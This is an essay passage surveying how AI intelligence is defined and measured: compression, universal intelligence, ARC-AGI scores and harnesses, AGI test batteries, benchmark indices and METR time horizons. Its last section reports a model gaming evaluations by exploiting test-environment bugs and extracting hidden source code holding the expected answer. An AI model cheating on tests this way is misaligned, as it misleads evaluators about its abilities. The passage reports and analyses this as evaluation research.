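Current chatbots answer requests of this kind easily. That counts against the octopus example as a prediction of how text-trained systems would fail, but it does not refute the argument about meaning, because a defender can say that the models have read a great deal of advice about bears. On that defence, though, no conversation, however good, could count as evidence of understanding. The second premise also describes current systems less well. Lin notes that developers increasingly train models on images and other media as well as text, and then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller's conclusion concerned systems trained on text alone, so it does not directly apply to such models.

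Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the first premise in 2022. They argued that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts, and that many meaningful words refer to nothing a speaker could point at. "Zeus" is one such word, yet people reason correctly about Zeus. If meaning lies partly in relations among internal states, a model trained on text could have some of it. Knowing the model's training data and objective would not settle whether it does. Researchers would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, as experiments that decode those states try to do.

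The example of the five towns on a road shows how far each side is right. Suppose the octopus overhears only the ten distances between the towns, whose names are new to it. It can work out the towns' order and spacing, because only one arrangement and its mirror image fit all ten distances. But it can't tell which end of the road is which, or where on Earth the towns are. Piantadosi and Hill consider knowing the layout a large part of meaning, whereas Bender and Koller think meaning requires a connection to the real road.

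### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

The strongest argument for treating language as evidence of intelligence is based on how well a model predicts text written by people, rather than on how its own sentences sound. To predict the last line of a proof or the culprit in a detective story, a system has to use the information in the earlier text that determines the answer. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link between prediction and compression to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, and in 2006 Marcus Hutter founded a prize for compressing text from Wikipedia.

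A small example shows why the two tasks are equivalent. Suppose a weather station reports one of four words each day, and a predictor gives rain a probability of 1/2, cloud 1/4, sun 1/8 and snow 1/8. Arithmetic coding, which *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) explains, turns a series of reports into a single number between 0 and 1. It divides the interval in proportion to the probabilities, keeps the part for the reported word, and divides that part again for the next word.

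| Word | Probability | Interval that remains | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| cloud | 1/4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 2 |
| rain | 1/2 | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 1 |

Every binary fraction that begins 0.0100 lies in the last interval, so the four bits 0100 are enough to send the message. The receiver runs the same predictor, makes the same divisions and recovers the words. A predictor that gave each word a probability of 1/4 would need six bits. If the words occur as often as the better predictor's probabilities imply, with rain on half of all days, that predictor needs an average of 1.75 bits a day instead of 2.

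A language model works the same way, except that it calculates new probabilities after every token. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the length of the code as approximately

Σ −log<sub>2</sub> p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and Σ adds up the penalties for all the tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the loss in bits. A token with a probability of one half has a penalty of one bit, which is the penalty of about 0.7 described earlier in different units.

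Language models compress data very well by this measure. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that a method based on a language model compressed Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for gzip, a common compression program. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), the language model Chinchilla reduced image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG format. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

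These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. It saves 15.1 percentage points over PNG, so it would have to compress more than 900 gigabytes of images before the space saved exceeded the size of the model.

The equivalence between prediction and compression also has a formal limit. Suppose a file contains a long sequence that looks random, followed by the short key from which a program generated it. A compressor that reads the whole file first can store just the key. A predictor that reads from left to right reaches the sequence before the key, so it can do little better than guess the sequence. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that good predictors correspond to good compressors that meet an extra condition, called monotonicity. The condition is necessary exactly when one-way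 functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

### Does better compression go with higher scores?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested the connection on 31 models from different developers. They collected recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have seen, and calculated how many bits per character each model needed to encode them. The correlation between this number and the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics was −0.93, where −1 would mean that scores rose in a perfectly straight line as the number of bits fell. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of about three percentage points.

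The relation was significantly weaker when the text did not match the benchmark, for example when the team compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages. The team also excluded three Qwen models from the mathematics fit because they had probably trained on benchmark questions and scored higher than their compression predicted. This supports using compression as a measure, since testers can replace the text with newer material at any time.

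Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation between compression and scores. They then built a broader set of tests in several programming languages and briefly trained each model to present its answers in the expected format. On one benchmark, StarCoder2-3B, a small model, gave 136 empty answers before this training and 1 after it. With these changes, compression correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. Equal savings in bits therefore multiply the score by the same factor, whereas in Huang and colleagues' linear relationship they add the same number of points. Neither pattern can continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

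As a network processes its input, it discards some of the information. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) measures how close this compression comes to the theoretical optimum. Across six model families, models closer to the optimum tended to do better on six benchmarks.

All three studies compare compression with benchmark scores, so they establish that one indicator of intelligence predicts another, but not that compressing text requires understanding it. A program that makes .zip files also compresses text, and few people would say that it understands the text. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) responds that all compression reflects some sensitivity to structure, but that it matters which structure. It contrasts the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer, who both compress what they record but gain very different predictive power from doing so. This response is persuasive, but it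 implies that a count of bits alone does not reveal what a system has understood.

Compression also fails to measure the systems that people use. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, which have only been pre-trained, because fine-tuning a model to answer questions makes it worse at predicting arbitrary text. Chatbots are fine-tuned, and post-training can make them much better at solving problems while their compression of ordinary text stays the same or gets worse.

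## Is intelligence success across many tasks, or efficient learning of new ones?

Compression cannot rank the chatbots that people use, so researchers mostly rank them by the tasks they complete. In the capability formula from the first section, whoever builds the test chooses the weight of each task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the founder of the Wikipedia compression prize, proposed a definition of intelligence that sets the weights by a general rule.

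### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment may be a game, a puzzle or a job, and it sends the agent rewards, which are numbers that show how well the agent is doing. With e standing for an environment, as before, their formula is

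Υ(π) = Σ<sub>e</sub> 2<sup>−K(e)</sup> V(π, e)

π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. V(π, e) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment e, scaled so that no environment gives more than 1 in total. Σ sums over every environment that a computer program could simulate. K(e) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on one chosen computer, the reference machine, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

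The halving expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards the same preference for simplicity.

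A case with only three environments shows what the weights do.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Medium | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Complex | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.233 | 0.203 |

Agent A ranks higher, although agent B gets a perfect score in two of the three environments. If the environments were weighted equally, agent B would rank higher, with an average of 0.83 to agent A's 0.37.

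The full measure gives a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it sums performance across many environments and Deep Blue could only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learner, which only records which actions have led to rewards, would score higher. They leave open how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

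### Why nobody can calculate the score

No program can calculate K for every input. If one could, a programmer could build it into a second program that goes through all strings of bits in order and prints the first one whose complexity is above a billion. The second program might be only a million bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program of under a billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist. Researchers can look for shorter descriptions of an environment, but they have no general way to know when they have found the shortest. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

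Legg and Hutter accept this because they were proposing a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but defining "random" as passing the available checks would be worse, because someone could then design a patterned sequence that passed them all. This argument is a good answer to the complaint that their measure is impractical.

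It does not help with the choice of reference machine. Adding a translator to a program written for one machine lets it run on another, so changing machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter consider this reassuring, but changing K by even a few bits changes the weights a lot. If the three environments above had complexities of 6, 4 and 2 bits on another machine instead of 2, 4 and 6, agent A's score would fall to 0.045 and agent B's would rise to 0.320, reversing their ranking.

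Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any strategy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, scores as close to the top of the scale as one likes on some reference machine. On such a machine, a very short program describes a world that stops all rewards as soon as the agent departs from the strategy, so that world gets nearly all the weight. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to get the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but it scores close to zero on a machine that gives nearly all the weight to a world where AIXI's first move forfeits every reward.

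Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory test for a natural one. Requiring that a machine be easy to translate into a trusted machine leaves open which machine to trust. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to create, is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

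Leike and Hutter also mention that an agent can score well without working anything out. In their version of the measure, rewards in the distant future count for very little, so an agent can come close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's early moves in a table. The table is like Block's vast store of prepared replies. The measure depends only on how much reward an agent gets, not on how it acquired its ability.

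### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. The definition therefore takes into account where the system's ability came from. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is what it meets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in which it must perform differ from the ones it has already dealt with.

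Three systems could play a new board game equally well even if one learned it in 50 practice games, another needed 5 million, and programmers built the winning strategy into the third. A test of playing strength could not distinguish them. By Chollet's definition, the system that needed 50 games is the most intelligent, because the others owe their skill to more experience or better priors. If the test only repeats positions from practice, none of them shows much intelligence, because the test requires no generalisation.

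Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers with unlimited priors or data can give a system high skill at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Legg and Hutter had come close to this view when they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A child can do less but learns fast, and they wrote that handling a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence.

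The formal version of Chollet's definition uses the same mathematics of program length as universal intelligence, so it also has to be approximated. Its scope is narrower, because Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks. He proposes comparing general AI with people, with both starting from similar basic knowledge. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. That seems right, and it is reason enough to measure how efficiently systems learn.

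### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet first tried to measure efficient learning with a set of puzzles published in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The puzzles limit the role of prior knowledge by relying only on basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, and they limit the role of experience by giving few examples and making every puzzle different.

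ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a system that kept training during the test reached 53.5%, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists another team's entry at 55.5%. Late that year OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, became the first general-purpose language models to make a large advance. The foundation released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. People spend about 300 seconds on each of its puzzles, compared with 30 on the original ones, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and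 GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The foundation suspects that part of this success comes from training data. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover the possible ones so densely that the model has little left to work out during the test. As evidence, the foundation reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. This strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC puzzles, though not that Google set out to train for the test.

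ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and must explore to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, then plan how to win. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words or numbers. Most are private so that developers cannot train on them.

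The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For one level it is

S = (h/a)<sup>2</sup>

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is roughly the median number among the people who completed the level. A system that needs ten times as many actions as people do gets 1% for the level. There is a small, capped bonus for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and people need 20 actions for each. A system that completes three levels in 20, 40 and 40 actions scores 1, 0.25 and 0.25 on them, and its score for the game is

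(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 15%

The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it, which was the requirement for including a game. The human figure in the formula comes only from people who completed the level. Matching it means doing as well as a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching a typical person.

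### A year's progress in six months

At release, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and the scoring rule was still changing. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a stricter human baseline, the second-best of ten players, under which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. The foundation's April revision used the median instead, and Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto follows the scores to July and remarks that on the current trend the benchmark would be exhausted by the end of the year, but it was exhausted in about two months.

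| Model | Reported in 2026 | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | official | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | official | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | official | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | OpenAI's own settings | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

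Developers had known the ARC-AGI-3 format since before Opus 5 was built, which raises the old worry that a high score reflects training on similar tasks rather than efficient learning of new ones. The Decoder's report on Opus 5 compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 only tied with two other models, and it improved much less on Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

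### The harness dispute

The foundation at first tested models without a harness because it held that a future AGI should not need people to prepare it for each new kind of task. A model received each frame of the game, and only its last visible reply carried over to the next turn. Early tests with Opus 4.6 also supported this policy. In a version of one game, the model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. In another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The harness contained people's strategies for particular games, and these did not transfer to the other game.

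OpenAI objected to a different feature of the test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with two general settings of its commercial service. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, whereas the official test discarded it after every action. The other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With these settings the model scored 38.3%, compared with the official 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times the official score, so the "tripled" in OpenAI's title presumably refers to a higher starting figure of its own. Chollet replied that harnesses built for the benchmark are still not allowed, but that settings available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3 are fair as long as testers report them along with the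 cost.

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for all developers and carries forward nothing except any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means keeping its hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than its best Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasises this gap. It also points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

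TNW is right about the comparison, but its title goes too far. Both harnesses ran the same model, and the Provider Adapter keeps the model's own work without supplying strategies for the games. People in the testing centre also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in this respect. The Standard score is better for comparing developers. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should succeed under Standard conditions, and on that view the 37-point gap between the two scores reflects a real shortcoming in Astra's ability to decide what to write down.

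### What Astra's scores mean for the efficiency definition

On the Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but it found that once a leading model works out how a game behaves, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. In a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt singles out how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. Sceptics who accept Chollet's definition can no longer say that current systems succeed only by trying a huge number of moves.

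The score covers only part of the definition, however. It counts moves in the game, but not the time a system spends thinking between them or anything it learned beforehand. Nobody has measured a person's lifetime of experience and Astra's training data on a common scale. The designers limit the advantage of prior knowledge by making each game new and building it only from basic notions, such as objects and simple physics. These precautions do not measure how much a system already knew, and the games become more familiar as developers learn what they are like.

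ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost beside score and describes true intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. By that standard, Astra is still well behind people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they solved it. The price of running a given level of AI has been falling quickly, but this does not affect efficiency under Chollet's 2019 definition, which measures it against priors and experience and leaves out the cost of computing.

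The two harness scores also show that learning efficiency is a property of the whole system, not of the weights alone. Astra's weights did not change during a game, so it had to keep anything it learned in its notes or its stored reasoning. When the harness discarded the reasoning, Astra learned less efficiently with the same weights. Wu makes a related point about needing somewhere to store what one learns by comparing two map users, only one of which can write a new map.

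ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, whereas ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals. This is a fair limit, and the foundation said before any system did well that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But it also calls the gap between AI and people a moving target that requires new benchmarks as AI advances. No single result can show that a system meets a definition covering every human skill, so the definition's supporters need to say in advance which results together would be enough.

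### Testing machines as psychologists test people

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, specifies a collection of tasks. It relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of intelligence testing. Psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that scores on some tests are especially closely correlated. A statistical method called factor analysis finds these groups of tests, and the theory treats each group as measuring a broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted tests designed for people. A system that passes everything scores 100%, which they count as AGI.

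| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Newer models have since overtaken the ones scored here, but the uneven profile is still instructive. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, up to calculus, and zero for storing new memories. A person who had never been able to store memories could not have learned calculus, so a person's knowledge is evidence of memory. A language model can have the knowledge without the memory because it learns in training, and its weights stay fixed afterwards.

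This is a reason to doubt that the factors found in humans divide up machine abilities correctly. Factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, and people share a kind of brain and much of their upbringing. AI systems may not vary in the same way. If they don't, doing well on a few tests of an ability would be weak evidence of the rest of that ability. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the analysis on scores from many AI systems. Legg and Hutter also suggest that intelligence may come from capacities humans lack, which human tests don't measure.

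Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable defence, since they set out to define human-level AI and people are the obvious standard for that. Aguilera Briones adds that a theory that AI developers cannot revise keeps the threshold stable, though testers still choose the weights, the conditions for memory and the way of combining scores. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten abilities omit six physical or sensory ones from a standard list of sixteen. That list also treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as a single ability. Merging the two here and weighting the remaining nine abilities equally would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

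The method of averaging matters much more. An ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because both scored zero on storing new memories. Composite indices and time horizons, which also summarise performance on many tasks, require similar choices.

Adaptation is one of the smallest items in the battery, worth one point out of 100. A card-sorting game tests whether the player can discover an unstated rule from being told whether each choice is right or wrong. GPT-5 did not earn the point. ARC-AGI-3 bases its entire score on a harder version of the same skill, so a system that improved only at discovering hidden rules could gain most of the available points on ARC-AGI-3 but just one on the battery.

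## How well do benchmark scores measure anything beyond the benchmark?

People use benchmark scores mainly to judge how a system would do on other tasks. The best reason to think this works is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

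### One scale for many benchmarks

This agreement lets researchers combine benchmarks into a single index, but few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They assumed that three numbers determine each score:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

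C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one and a new model scores 50% on the hard one, but neither has taken the other's test. A third model scores 90% on the easy benchmark and 10% on the hard one. By the formula, its capability is 22 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 22 points below the hard one's. The new model is therefore 44 points above the old one.

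Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so a program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks, uses this approach. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The formula gives the same scores if all the capabilities and difficulties shift by the same amount, or if the scale stretches and the slopes shrink to match, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

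A benchmark's slope affects how large a gain in ability a jump in score represents. Epoch gives ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model must gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 to do so on WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues found that one number per model reproduced the scores well. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, it accounted for 71% of the variation on average, though they had fitted the number to those same results. The capability of the leading models rose each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and it rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. The acceleration is less certain than the rise, because the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none.

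The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions stayed the same. Choosing the benchmarks therefore amounts to choosing μ in the capability formula.

### Why the scores agree

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) checks AI benchmarks for two patterns of correlation, following Cronbach and Meehl's approach to construct validity. Different tests of mathematical reasoning, for example, should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). Epoch's benchmarks do well on the first check and poorly on the second. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks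 in different categories. A mathematics benchmark evidently measures something consistent, but little of it seems specific to mathematics.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the choice of models. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, shoe size predicts vocabulary, because older pupils have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch points out that scores on different benchmarks similarly correlate across many years of models, because the newest models beat the oldest at almost everything. Among models released within a year or so of one another, the rankings may differ more from one benchmark to another.

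In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for other patterns in the scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum captured about half the variation and gave similar, positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second, which was hard to distinguish from noise, was high for models that did well at operating computers and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Burnham had filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

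Burnham considers two explanations for the first sum. There may be a single underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. Both would produce nearly the same table of scores. Burnham thinks "Claudiness" slightly favours the second, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and, when he wrote, its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

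If there is one underlying ability, a high index is a good sign even for tasks that no developer has prepared for, but if there are many, it is a good sign only for the kinds of task that developers have worked on.

### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes what tasks require using 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes a person. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and for a sample of them its ratings were close to those that five people had agreed on.

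The team then tested 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To stop other difficulties from interfering, they counted a question towards a scale only if none of its other demands was higher. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, this measure is meant to describe the model regardless of the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, answered 62% of the questions on the natural science scale correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the hardest of these questions 500 times would push the percentage below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3.

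The ratings also show what existing benchmarks test. A civil service examination meant to measure logical reasoning also made heavy demands on most of the other abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version of this work that *Nature* published in April 2026, adds that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another. A report of a reasoning score therefore needs to include which demands the test made, and at what level.

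For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a program that used the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing correctly to predict success on single questions. Their main measure was how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. Using a model's average benchmark score as the prediction would give only 0.5, because every question would get the same chance. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its predictions got worse faster as the material became less familiar.

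Microsoft's summary says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is GPT-4o's 0.88 on familiar tasks, which fell to 0.85 on unseen tasks. Both figures are the probability that the method ranks two questions correctly, not the share of its forecasts that are correct.

These results are good evidence that benchmarks can reveal something that carries over to other tasks, if someone first works out what the questions demand. The drop to 0.75 came mostly from models that reason at length, which have since become the leading kind. The most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the 20 benchmarks already had too few questions hard enough for it.

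### Faulty questions

All these methods use the scores without checking them, but some scores are wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a program checks each proposed repair by running tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of these problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

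The audit concentrated on suspicious problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But those faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the 500, which is larger than the gap between many competing models' scores. The two faults also make each other worse, because faulty tests can reject a model's own correct solution, while a model that remembers the original repair from its training can pass them. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more remembered repairs rather than better programming.

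### When nobody can say what counts as success

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. A time horizon in hours is easier to interpret than a capability score in index points, and the two measures agree well. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. SWE-bench Verified scores alone predicted it less accurately than guessing the average would have, even though both tests concern software. However, this comparison rests on few models.

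When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it calculated the model's time horizon under three scoring rules but could not settle on one number. METR (2026) reports that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness, where cheating means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

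| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The time horizon depends on how cheating attempts are scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take people 12 hours, and it solves four, fails four and cheats on two. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are left out and 60% if they count as successes. Its time horizon on these tasks would then be below 12 hours, exactly 12 hours or above 12 hours, respectively.

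Each of the three rules has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats skill at finding loopholes as skill at software engineering. Leaving it out removed all of Sol's data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the estimate also depends on that wording.

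METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgement is sensible, but the test was meant to provide independent evidence, and METR relied on the developer's own results to interpret it.

Zhou and colleagues count task length as a source of difficulty separate from any ability. If a model gets each of ten simple sums right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time, although doing ten requires no more mathematical knowledge than doing one. A short time horizon may likewise reflect small errors that add up. This possibility matters more to someone studying what a model understands than to someone who needs the whole job finished.

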